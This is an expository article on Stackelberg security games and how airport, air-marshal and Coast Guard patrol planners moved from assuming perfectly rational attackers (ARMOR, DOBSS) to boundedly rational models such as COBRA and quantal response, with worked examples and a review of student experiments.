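# From perfectly rational to boundedly rational attackers in deployed security games

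## The security game and the assumption of an optimal attacker

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few patrols to guard every target, and an attacker, who can study the patrols before choosing where to strike. It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed markets in which one firm moves first and its rival responds. In the 2000s, computer scientists at the University of Southern California turned the model into scheduling software. The police at Los Angeles airport began using the program ARMOR in August 2007, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service began limited use of a sister program, IRIS, in October 2009 (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010, *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*). Later programs planned patrols for the US Coast Guard and for rangers in wildlife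 parks.

The early programs assumed an attacker who never makes a mistake. He knows how likely each target is to be guarded and picks the one that is best for him. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) calls this assumption unrealistic. Planning against a flawless attacker can fail badly when the real attacker makes mistakes, even though it seems cautious, and a game with two targets is enough to show this. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the same games to plan audits of AI systems. It lists as an open problem what such plans can guarantee against attackers weaker or more realistic than the very strong one the games assume.

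### Targets, patrols and coverage

A security game has a list of targets, such as airport terminals, flights or stretches of a park. The defender spreads a limited number of patrols over them, and the attacker strikes one target. Each target has four payoffs, one for each side if a patrol is there during the attack and one for each side if no patrol is there. In an example from *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009), the defender gets 5 for stopping the attack and −20 for missing it, while the attacker gets −10 and 30, respectively.

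Nothing else counts. If the attacker hits terminal 1 while it is empty, the defender's loss is the same whether her patrol was standing at terminal 2 or at terminal 3. This simplification makes large games manageable. There are about 17 trillion ways to place 10 patrols on 100 targets, but the payoffs depend on only 100 numbers, one for each target. Each of these numbers is the target's coverage, the probability that a patrol protects it when the attack comes. Write c(t) for the coverage of target t. The attacker's expected payoff from striking t is then

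A(t) = c(t) × (his payoff at t with a patrol there) + (1 − c(t)) × (his payoff at t with no patrol there),

and the defender's expected payoff D(t) has the same form with her own two numbers in place of his. With coverage of one half, the attacker in the example expects 10 and the defender −7.5. At three quarters the attacker expects exactly nothing. More coverage of a target always helps the defender if the attack comes there, and always hurts the attacker; the definition of the game requires this.

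A fixed timetable would leave some targets with zero coverage at predictable hours, and an attacker who watched for a few weeks would find these gaps. So the defender draws each day's schedule at random, but must decide what odds to give each target. Equal odds would send patrols to targets that hardly matter. Odds in proportion to each target's value are better, but Jain and colleagues point out that they still don't account for an intelligent attacker, who will look at the odds and switch to the target that now offers the best chance. The defender uses the game to choose odds that already allow for this response.

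The attacker moves second because the defender has to guard the site every day, while the attacker needs to strike only once and can take his time beforehand. In the model, the defender commits to a randomised plan, and the attacker learns its probabilities but not the draw for the day. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, stresses that the leader would have no reason to randomise if the other player saw the outcome of the draw before acting. Committing first is an advantage. In a small example from Conitzer, the leader earns 1 when both players move at once, 2 when she commits to a single action, and almost 2.5 when she commits to a near-even mix of two actions, because the commitment changes which reply is best for the other player.

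The attacker may not watch the patrols before striking, since surveillance costs money and undercover officers are hard to spot. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) shows that if any patrol may leave out any part of its route, the plan that is best against a watching attacker is also an equilibrium plan in the game where both sides move at the same time. A defender who is unsure about surveillance can therefore keep that plan. Los Angeles airport meets the condition, but the air marshals do not, because a marshal has to fly a complete tour and cannot skip the middle leg.

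### The optimal attacker and the problem of ties

An optimal attacker, also called a perfectly rational attacker, knows the coverage of every target and always strikes the one with the highest A(t). This assumes that his surveillance is accurate, that he calculates without error, and that the planner has specified his payoffs correctly.

Given such an attacker, the planner can find her best plan by going through the targets one at a time. For each target, she uses a standard linear program to find the coverage plan that serves her best among those that make this target an optimal choice for him. She then keeps the best of the resulting plans. If several targets tie for the highest A(t), the attacker in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) breaks the tie in the defender's favour, by a surprising convention. The SSE is the standard solution in this literature, and An and colleagues note that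 all the deployed systems up to then had used it.

Ties are too common to dismiss as a technicality. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) calls them "a fundamentally recurring situation". If one target is clearly the most attractive, the defender can usually gain by moving some coverage to it from targets that the attacker is ignoring. She continues until a second target becomes equally attractive, and then a third, so good plans tend to end in a tie.

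The usual defence of assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour is that she can break the tie herself. If she slightly reduces coverage of the target she wants him to choose, he strictly prefers it, and she loses almost nothing. The opposite assumption, that he breaks ties against her, has the further drawback that a best plan may not exist.

The defence works when coverage can move freely between targets, but Guo and colleagues show that it can fail when patrols follow fixed routes. In their example, one patrol has four targets and four possible routes, and the defender's expected loss under the SSE is 1/3. Every small change to that plan sends the attacker to a target other than the one the SSE predicts, and the smallest loss she can secure with a similar plan is close to 2/3. A quite different plan would have held the loss to about 1/2. In randomly generated games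 with several hundred targets and three to five patrols, the SSE overstated what the defender could secure in 18 to 38 per cent of cases, depending on the setting. In 4 to 14 per cent it was also the wrong plan to choose. These games are artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about any particular airline network, but air marshals do have fixed routes. The problem also extends beyond fixed routes. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that in almost all leader-follower games whose best commitment is randomised, the follower has another equally good reply that leaves the leader worse off.

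### When the optimal attacker is not the worst one

A defender can plan without predicting the attacker by choosing the maximin plan, which makes the defender's worst outcome across all possible targets as good as possible. The plan does not use the attacker's payoffs, so mistakes about his motives or competence cannot affect it.

In a zero-sum game, where one side gains whatever the other loses, the maximin plan and the SSE are the same. An optimal attacker picks the target where he gains the most, which is also where the defender loses the most, so planning against him means planning for the worst case. Ties don't change this, because targets that are equally good for him are equally bad for her. Anyone who comes to security games with chess or poker in mind will expect the two plans to be the same in general.

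Korzhyk and colleagues observe that the deployed games were not zero-sum. An attacker may care about a target's propaganda value or the cost of mounting the attack, neither of which need matter much to the defender.

In a simple example, one patrol guards two targets, covering target 1 with probability c and target 2 with probability 1 − c. Target 1 might be a famous building that stands empty at night, and target 2 a little-known pumping station. If the attacked target is unprotected, the attacker gains 6 and the defender loses 2 at target 1, while the attacker gains 3 and the defender loses 20 at target 2. If the patrol catches the attacker, both sides receive 0.

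The attacker expects 6(1 − c) from target 1 and 3c from target 2. Both equal 2 when c = 2/3. For any smaller c he attacks target 1, and the defender's expected loss, 2(1 − c), falls as c rises. For any larger c he attacks target 2, and her expected loss jumps to 20c, which is more than 13. She therefore wants the highest c at which he still attacks target 1. The SSE assumes that he breaks the tie at c = 2/3 by attacking target 1, so she chooses that value and her expected loss is 0.67.

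Her expected loss is 7.0 if he splits the tie evenly and 13.3 if he takes target 2. The maximin plan instead sets c = 1/11 to equalise her own two losses, 2(1 − c) and 20c, so she never loses more than 1.82 in expectation.

| Plan | Coverage of target 1 | Coverage of target 2 | Expected loss if he strikes target 1 | Expected loss if he strikes target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSE | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 13.3 |
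| Maximin | 1/11 | 10/11 | 1.82 | 1.82 |

The usual defence of the tie-break applies here because no fixed routes prevent the defender from adjusting the coverage slightly. If she lowers c from 2/3 to 0.66, target 1 is worth 2.04 to the attacker and target 2 is worth 1.98, so an optimal attacker strictly prefers target 1, and the defender's expected loss is 0.68. But this adjustment protects her only against an attacker who is exactly optimal. If he slightly overestimates the coverage of target 1, believing that the patrol visits it on 67 days in a hundred rather than 66, he chooses target 2, and her expected loss rises to 13.2. The same happens if the planner slightly underestimates the value of target 2 to the attacker, recording it as 3 when it is 3.2.

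Under the SSE, each attack on target 2 instead of target 1 increases the defender's expected loss by 12.7. The SSE and maximin plans do equally well when one attack in eleven goes to target 2, and the maximin plan is better when more do. The same fraction applies if the attacker cannot watch the patrols. Korzhyk and colleagues' result implies that c = 2/3 is then still an equilibrium plan, but in that equilibrium the attacker strikes target 2 one time in eleven, and the defender's expected loss is 1.82, which is higher than under the SSE.

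If the defender's losses are swapped, so that target 1 costs her 20 and target 2 costs her 2, the SSE still sets c = 2/3 and only the predicted target changes. Korzhyk and colleagues prove the general result behind this, which is that every SSE plan minimizes the attacker's best expected payoff when patrols may skip parts of their routes. In the original example that minimum is 2, while the maximin plan lets him expect 5.45. Minimizing what he can win is the same as minimizing what she can lose only when his gains match her losses. In Korzhyk and colleagues' own example, three targets are equally attractive to the attacker, and the defender gains 1, 2 or 3 by catching him there. Minimizing his payoff means covering each target with probability 1/3, whereas the maximin plan uses 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11.

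Kim and colleagues describe the assumption that the attacker is watching as "a conservative design principle", because a plan that withstands partial leaks should also do well in milder settings. That reasoning is reasonable for surveillance, but it does not extend to the attacker's skill. In the two-target game, the defender's expected loss rises twentyfold when the attacker becomes slightly worse at pursuing his own interests.

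The drawback of the maximin plan is that it uses patrols to guard against attacks that nobody may want to make. Against an optimal attacker, the defender's expected loss is 1.82 under the maximin plan and 0.67 under the SSE. The gap widens as target 2 becomes less attractive to the attacker. If his gain there fell from 3 to 0.1, her expected loss under the SSE would fall to about 0.03, but under the maximin plan, which ignores his payoffs, it would stay at 1.82. A planner with hundreds of targets and a handful of boats seldom has enough patrols to treat every target as equally likely to appeal to the attacker.

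### Between the optimal attacker and the worst one

Most real attackers presumably fall somewhere in between. Such attackers are called boundedly rational, which means that they depart from the optimal choice because of limited information, attention or calculation. The idea goes back to 1955, when the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the all-knowing "economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing power living creatures have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the label now covers a wide range of accounts that depart from perfect rationality. A boundedly rational attacker does not behave randomly. He still leans towards the targets that are better for him, and a planner can use that regularity if she can describe it.

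One way to model an imperfect attacker is to bound the size of his errors. The planner assumes he may strike any target whose expected payoff to him is within some margin of the best, and prepares for the strike that would hurt her most. In the two-target game, a margin of 1 means keeping c just below 5/9, so that the attacker's expected payoff from target 1 is more than 1 above that from target 2. The planner's expected loss is then 0.89, modestly higher than the 0.67 she would expect against an optimal attacker. But if the attacker errs by more than the margin, she still loses about 11.

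The defender can also model the attacker's errors with probabilities, so that he attacks better targets more often but not always. The best-known such model, quantal response, has a single parameter that sets how close his choices are to optimal, from random at one extreme to always optimal at the other. The result of the two-target game depended on the share of attacks that go to target 2. A model like this predicts that share and how it changes with the coverage. Its recommendations can be poor if the attacker's errors don't follow the assumed pattern.

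Alternatively, the defender can use records of past choices or attacks to estimate what attracts the attacker and how consistently he acts on it. This approach relies least on theory but needs the most data. It is therefore better suited to a wildlife park, where rangers find snares season after season, than to an airport, which may go for decades without an attack.

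## Airport and air-marshal patrols, and the first corrections for human error

Several people had been arrested for plotting against Los Angeles airport, but planners could learn almost nothing from a few foiled plots about how the next attacker would choose between terminals. The designers of ARMOR and IRIS instead took the attacker's payoffs from security experts and assumed that he would maximize his expected payoff without error. Within about two years, members of the same research group were testing that assumption on students, whose choices often left the defender with a much lower payoff than the model predicted.

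### What the programs scheduled

From August 2007, ARMOR chose where and when the airport police set up vehicle checkpoints on the inbound roads. From November 2007, it also assigned bomb-sniffing dogs to terminals. Pita, Jain and colleagues report in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* that the police had previously alternated their checkpoints, so a road with a checkpoint one day had none the next. Anyone watching for a week could have worked out the pattern. By January 2009, officers at ARMOR-scheduled checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles, according to Jain and colleagues.

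The payoffs for a road depended on the damage an attacker could do by using it, his capability, and the chance of catching him at a checkpoint there, which falls as traffic grows. Even a captured attacker might benefit from publicity. Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues explain in *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning* that experts supplied secret formulae for calculating payoffs from conditions such as passenger loads, so officers did not have to enter numbers for each schedule.

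The airport police were worried about several kinds of attacker, from well-financed terrorists to amateurs and smugglers, and considered at least four types necessary. ARMOR gave each type its own payoffs and a probability of being the attacker, for example 20 per cent for the terrorists and 80 per cent for the amateurs. The types differed in their aims and capabilities, but ARMOR assumed that each would attack optimally, so the mixture accounted for uncertainty about what the attacker wanted but not about his ability to choose the best attack.

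The designers estimated the probability of each attacker type by judgement, so they tested how much these estimates affected the plan. In an example with two types and two checkpoints, the plan barely changed as the probability of one type went from 10 to 90 per cent. This suggests that errors in the estimates may matter little, but the test did not vary how well the attackers chose their targets.

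Officers could override the schedule by forcing a checkpoint at a particular time, forbidding one, or requiring at least one within a set of time slots. Suppose the plan puts checkpoints on roads A and B with probability 70 per cent, on A and C with 15 per cent, and on B and C with 15 per cent. If an officer forbids C, checkpoints on A and B become certain. Frequent overrides would therefore make the schedule predictable again. ARMOR warned officers when they forced an unlikely combination or forbade a likely one, but they could still go ahead. Officers also disliked the first dog-patrol schedules, which were too detailed, and preferred looser ones that let them respond to events.

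IRIS dealt with a much larger problem. Its targets were tens of thousands of flights a day, and each marshal had to fly a complete tour that fit the timetable. ARMOR's solver listed every combination of patrols and could not handle a problem this large. IRIS instead used ERASER-C, which assigns a probability to each tour rather than to each combination of tours. *IRIS*, by Tsai, Rathi and colleagues, gives an example in which three guards protect 20 targets grouped into ten fixed pairs. The older method needs 120 combinations, while ERASER-C needs only the ten pairs.

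The number of payoffs was also a problem. One week of data in a restricted test contained 2,571 flights, which would have required 10,284 numbers at four payoffs per flight. The designers instead asked for values of attributes that many flights share, using a standard method for estimating terrorism risk from threat, vulnerability and consequence. This took 114 numbers, regardless of how many flights there were. However, a mistake about one attribute affects every flight that has it. Staff with specific intelligence could edit the payoffs of a single flight, draw another schedule from the same probabilities, or reassign marshals by hand.

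A third program, GUARDS, extended the approach to the Transportation Security Administration, which protects airports across the United States. Pita, Tambe and colleagues developed it with the agency to allocate staff among airport security tasks (*GUARDS*). In its model, attackers could choose methods designed to get round particular security measures. The agency began evaluating it in autumn 2010.

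### How DOBSS computed a plan

ARMOR's solver was DOBSS, the Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver. "Bayesian" means that there are several attacker types and the defender knows the probability of each. The inputs are these probabilities, the possible police allocations, the attacker's choices, and both sides' payoffs for each type. The largest game for the dog patrols had 784 allocations and eight attacker choices per type.

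DOBSS has to find x(i), the probability of using allocation i. It also has a variable q(l, j) for each attacker type l and target j, which is 1 if that type attacks that target and 0 otherwise. Let p(l) be the probability of type l, and let R(l, i, j) and C(l, i, j) be the payoffs to the police and the attacker when the police use allocation i and type l attacks target j. DOBSS maximises the expected payoff of the police,

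Σ p(l) × R(l, i, j) × x(i) × q(l, j), summed over all types, allocations and targets.

The probabilities x(i) must add up to 1, and each type must attack exactly one target or, where the game allows it, stay at home. So far nothing makes the attacker act in his own interest. Left like this, the program would simply assign him the target that suits the police best. A further constraint prevents this. For every type l and target j,

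0 ≤ a(l) − Σ C(l, i, j) × x(i) ≤ (1 − q(l, j)) × M,

where the sum runs over the allocations, a(l) is a number that the solver must find, and M is a very large constant. The sum is what type l expects to gain by attacking target j. The left-hand inequality makes a(l) at least as large as his expected payoff from any target. If he does not attack j, the right-hand side is M, which is too large to restrict anything. If he does attack j, the right-hand side is zero, so his expected payoff from j must equal a(l). The target he attacks is therefore always one that gives him the highest payoff available.

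In the two-target game from the previous section, if the program has the attacker strike target 1, the constraint keeps c, the coverage of target 1, at or below 2/3. If it has him strike target 2, c must be at least 2/3. The best c for the defender is 2/3 in both cases, but her expected loss is far smaller in the first, so DOBSS keeps that result. At c = 2/3 the constraint permits either attack, and the maximisation selects the one the defender prefers. The program therefore produces the favourable tie-break of the strong Stackelberg equilibrium without a separate rule for ties.

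The objective multiplies two unknowns, x(i) and q(l, j), which is awkward for standard software. DOBSS therefore replaces each product with a single new variable and adds constraints so that every attacker type faces the same police plan. This gives a mixed-integer linear program, in which all the formulae are linear, some unknowns can be fractions, and others must be whole numbers.

The "decomposed" in DOBSS's name refers to keeping the attacker types separate. An older method merges them into one attacker whose strategy lists what each type would do. With four types and eight choices each, this merged attacker has 8⁴, or 4,096, strategies. DOBSS needs only 32 yes-or-no variables. On a week of dog-patrol games, it solved the case with four types within 80 seconds, while the older method could not solve cases with more than two types within 20 minutes.

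The output is a probability for each allocation, and ARMOR drew the actual schedule from these probabilities. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, says the plan makes the best use of a fixed number of police and dogs, "assuming the rewards are accurately modeled". This also depends on the attacker maximising those rewards. In the paper's evaluation, three dog teams scheduled by DOBSS outperformed six teams assigned uniformly at random, with expected payoffs of 1.37 and −1.47 respectively on one Friday. These figures come from the model and assume an attacker who responds optimally.

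Evidence from the airport was limited. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues (2009) say that the police reported more arrests for offences such as drug violations and concealed firearms after ARMOR came into use. The designers had already warned that arrests at the checkpoints did not come from a controlled experiment. The people arrested may also have had little in common with the attackers in the model, who study the probabilities before they attack.

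### Why the designers assumed an optimal attacker

One alternative was to send patrols where attacks had been most frequent. Jain and colleagues call such a policy "essentially reactive", because an intelligent attacker would adapt faster than the patrols. Tsai and colleagues explain that places with few past attacks would get few patrols, and attackers who noticed would move there. Past frequencies reflect attackers' choices under the old patrols, but a planner needs to know how those choices will change under the new ones.

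Once experts have supplied the attacker's payoffs, the optimal-attacker model predicts his response to any plan without behavioural data. Quantal response would have needed data on how often people make mistakes of different sizes. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, name this need for prior data and the difficulty of computing a plan from the model as major drawbacks of quantal response. Ordóñez and colleagues list attackers who deviate from rational behaviour among the topics for future research.

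So the assumption was a sensible, though not cautious, starting point for a team that had payoffs but no records of behaviour.

### COBRA: a margin for error and a bias towards even odds

Pita and colleagues addressed human error with COBRA (Combined Observability and Rationality Assumption). They introduced it at a conference in 2009 along with two other methods, BRASS and GUARD, which they treated as special cases of COBRA in their 2010 paper. COBRA starts from DOBSS and adds two parameters, ε for imprecise choices and α for mistaken beliefs about coverage. Neither requires a full statistical model of the attacker's errors.

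The parameter ε is the margin of error described at the end of the previous section. Let A* be the attacker's highest expected payoff from any target under the defender's plan. COBRA treats target t as a possible choice whenever

A(t) > A* − ε.

It then plans for the worst of these choices. In the program, q can now equal 1 for several targets at once, and the solver maximises a new variable that cannot exceed the defender's expected payoff at any of them. The defender plans for the worst because she has no basis for saying which of the near-best targets the attacker will choose, not because he necessarily wants to hurt her.

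When ε is zero and the attacker's beliefs are accurate, COBRA gives the same plan as DOBSS, including the favourable tie-break. When ε is more than twice the attacker's largest payoff, the attacker might choose any target, so COBRA gives the maximin plan. In a zero-sum game, ε makes no difference because any mistake by the attacker helps the defender.

The parameter α comes from psychological research on how people judge probabilities. People with no information about a set of possible events tend to treat them all as equally likely, and they are slow to abandon this view as evidence arrives. Psychologists call this anchoring. COBRA models it as a weighted average. If the defender has n possible allocations and uses allocation i with probability x(i), the attacker believes the probability to be

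x′(i) = α × (1/n) + (1 − α) × x(i).

The value of α ranges from 0, for an attacker who knows the plan exactly, to 1, for an attacker who has seen nothing and believes that all allocations are equally likely. COBRA uses the probabilities the attacker believes to predict what he will attack, and the true probabilities to calculate what the defender will lose.

In the two-target game, an attacker with an α of 0.5 believes that the coverage of target 1 is 0.25 + 0.5c. He prefers target 1 as long as he believes its coverage is below 2/3, so the defender can raise c to 5/6. Her expected loss falls from 0.67 to 0.33 because she can guard target 1 more heavily than he realises. If he has watched closely and knows that c is 5/6, he attacks target 2 and her expected loss is 16.7. At an α of 1, she guards target 1 all the time. She then loses nothing against an attacker who has seen nothing, but 20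 against one who has watched for a few days.

Adding a margin ε makes the plan much safer. With an α of 0.5 and an ε of 1, the believed coverage must be at most 5/9, so c is at most 11/18, or about 0.61. The defender's expected loss is 0.78, even if the attacker knows the true coverage and chooses optimally. So ε protects the defender against a range of mistakes, while a plan that uses only α relies on the attacker making a particular one.

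### Pirates, doors and students

Pita and colleagues ran experiments because no proof can show that a plan works against people who make mistakes. In total, 218 people played 2,960 games. The main experiment used 178 engineering students at the University of Southern California, who each played 14 games in random order. In each game, three pirates guarded eight doors, one for each terminal at the airport, and the student chose one door to rob. Students could see the rewards and penalties for both sides. They started with $8, gained or lost 15 cents per point, and earned $13.09 on average.

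The four payoff tables had rewards from 1 to 10 and penalties from −1 to −10, a scale similar to the airport's. Three were deliberately designed to be difficult for DOBSS, because a tiny departure from the predicted choice could greatly reduce the pirates' payoff. The worst such departure gave them an expected payoff of −4.56 in table one, −4.21 in table two and −3.16 in table three. Table four was zero-sum, so departures could not hurt the pirates.

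Before choosing a door, students saw the pirates' positions for 0, 5 or 20 rounds, or saw the exact coverage of every door, which the experimenters counted as unlimited observation. Forty students played each combination of payoff table, plan and observation level, except that with no observations the experimenters could score the same 40 choices against every plan. They scored each plan by the pirates' expected payoff at the doors the students chose, so the score did not depend on where the pirates happened to stand.

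The experimenters set ε at 2.5 throughout, partly so that COBRA's plans would differ clearly from those of both DOBSS and maximin. This value made three or four doors possible choices. The standard version of COBRA lowered α from 1 with no observations to 0 with unlimited observation. Another version kept α at its five-observation value, and the experimenters expected it to do badly when students knew more.

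Payoff table one shows why the plans performed so differently. The figures below are expected points. The pirates' figures come from Pita and colleagues, and the students' follow from the payoffs and coverage. The COBRA plan is the version with constant α, which is 0.37 in this table.

| Door | Student, DOBSS plan | Pirates, DOBSS plan | Student, COBRA plan | Pirates, COBRA plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
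| 1 | 1.0 | −5.0 | 1.0 | −5.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | −1.0 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 3.1 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 1.4 | −1.4 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| 6 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | −0.3 |
| 8 | 1.4 | −4.6 | 0.5 | −3.3 |

Under the DOBSS plan, six doors are equally good for the student. The plan's predicted payoff of 0.39 for the pirates depends on the student choosing door 7, where they do best. With unlimited observation, only 12.5 per cent of students chose a door as good for the pirates as that one, and the pirates' average payoff was −2.19. The maximin plan would have guaranteed them −1.63.

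Not all of this shortfall is evidence of bounded rationality. Perfectly rational students who split the six-way tie evenly would have given the pirates about −1.0, which accounts for more than half of it. Some of the rest may come from cautious students who took the certain point behind door 1, which the pirates never guarded. A DOBSS plan with slightly lower coverage at door 7 to break the tie would have helped separate the weakness of the tie-break from the students' errors, but the experiment did not include one.

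The COBRA plan avoids the problem in two ways. Door 3 is clearly the best choice for the student, and the pirates' expected payoff is the same at five of the eight doors, so it hardly matters to them if he misjudges which of the five is best. With unlimited observation, 95 per cent of students chose one of the five. The pirates averaged −0.33, almost exactly COBRA's predicted payoff. Against an optimal attacker who broke ties in the pirates' favour, the pirates would have done 0.69 points better with DOBSS.

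The advantage did not hold in every case. The next table compares COBRA with DOBSS across the payoff tables. A difference counts as significant if its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance if the plans were equal, is 0.05 or less.

| Payoff table | No observations | 5 observations | 20 observations | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One and two | COBRA better (p ≤ 0.04) | COBRA with constant α better (p ≤ 0.033) | COBRA with constant α better (p ≤ 0.033) | COBRA with constant α better (p ≤ 0.033) |
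| Three | COBRA better (p ≤ 0.04) | No significant difference | No significant difference | DOBSS better (p ≤ 0.036) |
| Four (zero-sum) | COBRA ahead, not significant | COBRA better (p ≤ 0.005) | Standard COBRA gives the same plan | Standard COBRA gives the same plan |

The results for payoff tables one and two are the strongest evidence for COBRA, but they need some care. When students had made observations, Pita and colleagues pooled the data from the two tables, after a test found no difference between them. In the pooled data, the version with constant α beat every rival, though they had expected a different version to win. They also compared averages after discarding the highest and lowest results, a standard way to handle irregular data. This is a little awkward for a security planner, who most wants to count the rare and very damaging attacks.

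In payoff table three, where departures from the predicted choice did less damage, the DOBSS plan did best when students knew the coverage exactly. The experimenters then tried an α of 0.5 on 40 new students and got −1.35, against −1.5 for DOBSS. They chose this value after seeing the first results, so the test shows that a suitable α existed but not that a planner would have found it in advance.

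Further tests made α harder to interpret. When students had seen nothing of the coverage, the pirates did better as α rose in all four payoff tables, as anchoring predicts. In table two, their average rose from −1.46 at an α of 0 to 0.7 at an α of 1. But when students were shown the exact coverage and had no need to guess, intermediate values of α still did best in the first three tables. Pita and colleagues suggest that people struggle to compare doors when coverage is spread almost evenly, and that a higher α helps by producing a simpler plan. If so, α had become a setting that the experimenters could adjust until the plan worked, rather than a measure of what the attacker did not know.

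### How far students can stand in for terrorists

In the doctoral thesis *The Human Element*, Pita (2012) responds to the objection that engineering students are not terrorists. Nobody can run the experiment on real terrorists, so Pita relies on psychological research, which finds that they are, on the whole, psychologically normal and plan their attacks carefully. Like other people, they also have limited information and limited powers of calculation. Pita concludes that experiments on the general population give results "in the right direction" and adds that the same methods could help against burglary, fraud and other crimes whose perpetrators are more varied.

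The argument counters the claim that terrorists are too irrational for any such model, but it does less to show that they would make the same mistakes as the students. The students had to choose a door, and a wrong choice lost them at most 60 cents. A terrorist group can spend months on one decision, argue about it and call the attack off. More preparation might bring the group closer to the optimal choice, or its members might choose a target for reasons no outsider had thought of. Pita cites evidence that terrorists tend to avoid risk and suggests testing people with similar attitudes.

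The students also knew the payoffs exactly, because the experimenters had set them. At an airport, experts estimate what the attacker wants, so an attack on an unexpected target could result from his mistake or theirs. The margin ε is useful in either case, and Pita and colleagues say that its size should reflect uncertainty about the attacker's payoffs as well as his precision. The experiments therefore give a planner good reason to use some margin, but they don't show that 2.5 is the right one for Los Angeles.

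The case for applying α to an airport is much weaker. In the condition with no observations, COBRA's plan for payoff table two always kept the three pirates at the same three doors. This worked because the students could not see the pattern. Terrorists who watched the airport for even a few days would see which terminals never had a dog, and ARMOR's designers built it because they expected attackers to watch.

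Pita and colleagues suggested that their methods could improve security at the airport, but in late 2012 Pita's thesis still described DOBSS as the solver in use there. By then the US Coast Guard was using MATCH, a later method by Pita that also avoids a detailed model of human choice. Meanwhile, the experiments had produced thousands of recorded choices by people facing randomised patrols, which the designers of ARMOR didn't have in 2007. Pita and colleagues hoped to use these data to try a quantal response model.

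## Quantal response and how a patrol plan is computed from it

COBRA protects against attacks on any target within a margin ε of the attacker's best option and gives little weight to the rest. Real mistakes probably become rarer more gradually as they get larger. Quantal response models this by giving every target some probability of attack. An and colleagues believe the US Coast Guard's program for the port of Boston was the first real-world system to use it.

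### The logit formula

Statisticians use "quantal" for a choice among separate options, such as which bus to take. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, brought statistical models of such choices into game theory. Their players choose better strategies more often, but not always, and assume that their opponents do the same. Security games use the version known as the logit. The probability that the attacker chooses target t is

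q(t) = exp(λ × A(t)) / Σ exp(λ × A(s)), with the sum running over all targets s.

A(t) is again the attacker's expected payoff from striking t. The ratio of two targets' attack probabilities is exp(λ × the difference in their payoffs), so only payoff differences matter. When λ is 0.76, a value researchers later fitted to the students' choices in the COBRA experiments, one extra point makes a target about twice as likely to be attacked, and five extra points make it 45 times as likely. The attacker is therefore much less likely to make a large mistake than a small one.

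At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random. As λ grows, his choices concentrate on the target with the highest A(t), and in the limit he matches the optimal attacker except when targets tie. He splits his attacks evenly among tied targets at every λ, as Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Best Response*, whereas the strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) sends him to the tied target that the defender prefers. In the earlier game with the famous building and the pumping station, an even split raises the defender's expected loss under the SSE plan from 0.67 to 7.0.

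The same formula describes an attacker who tries to pick the best target but misjudges each payoff by a random amount. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) notes that the two descriptions are equivalent if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve. The errors shrink as λ grows, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points at λ = 0.5 and about 1.7 at λ = 0.76. They could be the attacker's own mistakes or reflect things he cares about that the planner left out of the attacker's payoffs.

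Since λ multiplies a payoff, its size depends on the units. If a planner records the payoffs in cents instead of dollars, the same attacker's λ becomes a hundred times smaller. Wu and colleagues, who put all payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, cite estimates of 7.6 from some experiments and of 4 to 16 from others. Pita, Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games*, warn that λ is "sensitive to the game payoff structure" and call tuning it a crucial step. A value fitted to students is therefore hard to apply to terrorists. It would be accurate only if a point on the experts' scale mattered to a terrorist as much as a few cents mattered to a student, and if both were equally careful.

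The formula can also overstate the chance of an attack on targets that resemble each other. Suppose two airport terminals are equally attractive, so each draws half the attacks. If the planner now lists the first terminal's two entrances as separate targets, with the same payoffs and coverage as before, the formula gives each of the three targets a third. The first terminal's share rises from a half to two thirds, although nothing at the airport has changed. This happens because the formula draws a separate Gumbel error for each entrance, whereas a real attacker who overrates one entrance would probably overrate the other too. A more elaborate model, the nested logit, groups similar targets, but Rahman and colleagues note that it takes more computation. With the plain logit, the planner's list of targets has to match the distinctions attackers make.

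### Why only the attacker makes mistakes

In McKelvey and Palfrey's equilibrium, both players make mistakes, and each allows for the other's. Security planners kept the attacker's mistakes but dropped the defender's. A computer chooses the defender's plan, so there is no reason to expect random errors in it, and Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, point out that adding some could only hurt her. Leaving them out also simplifies the model. The attacker sees the coverage before he acts, so the formula gives his choice probabilities directly, with no need to find two sets of probabilities that are consistent with each other.

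Level-k reasoning, a rival account of how people play, assumes that they think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player gives the best reply to a level-0 player, and so on. A combination of level-k reasoning and quantal response had best predicted people's behaviour in games where both sides move at once. Yang and colleagues did not use it because an attacker who has seen the plan does not need to guess what the defender will do.

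That argument depends on the attacker's surveillance, because an attacker who has seen little of the patrols has to guess at them again. Pita and colleagues handled this by giving the quantal response attacker COBRA's anchored estimate of the coverage instead of the true coverage. They tested this on people who had seen only five draws of the patrols and concluded that quantal response was still potentially the better method.

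### What planning for mistakes gains and costs

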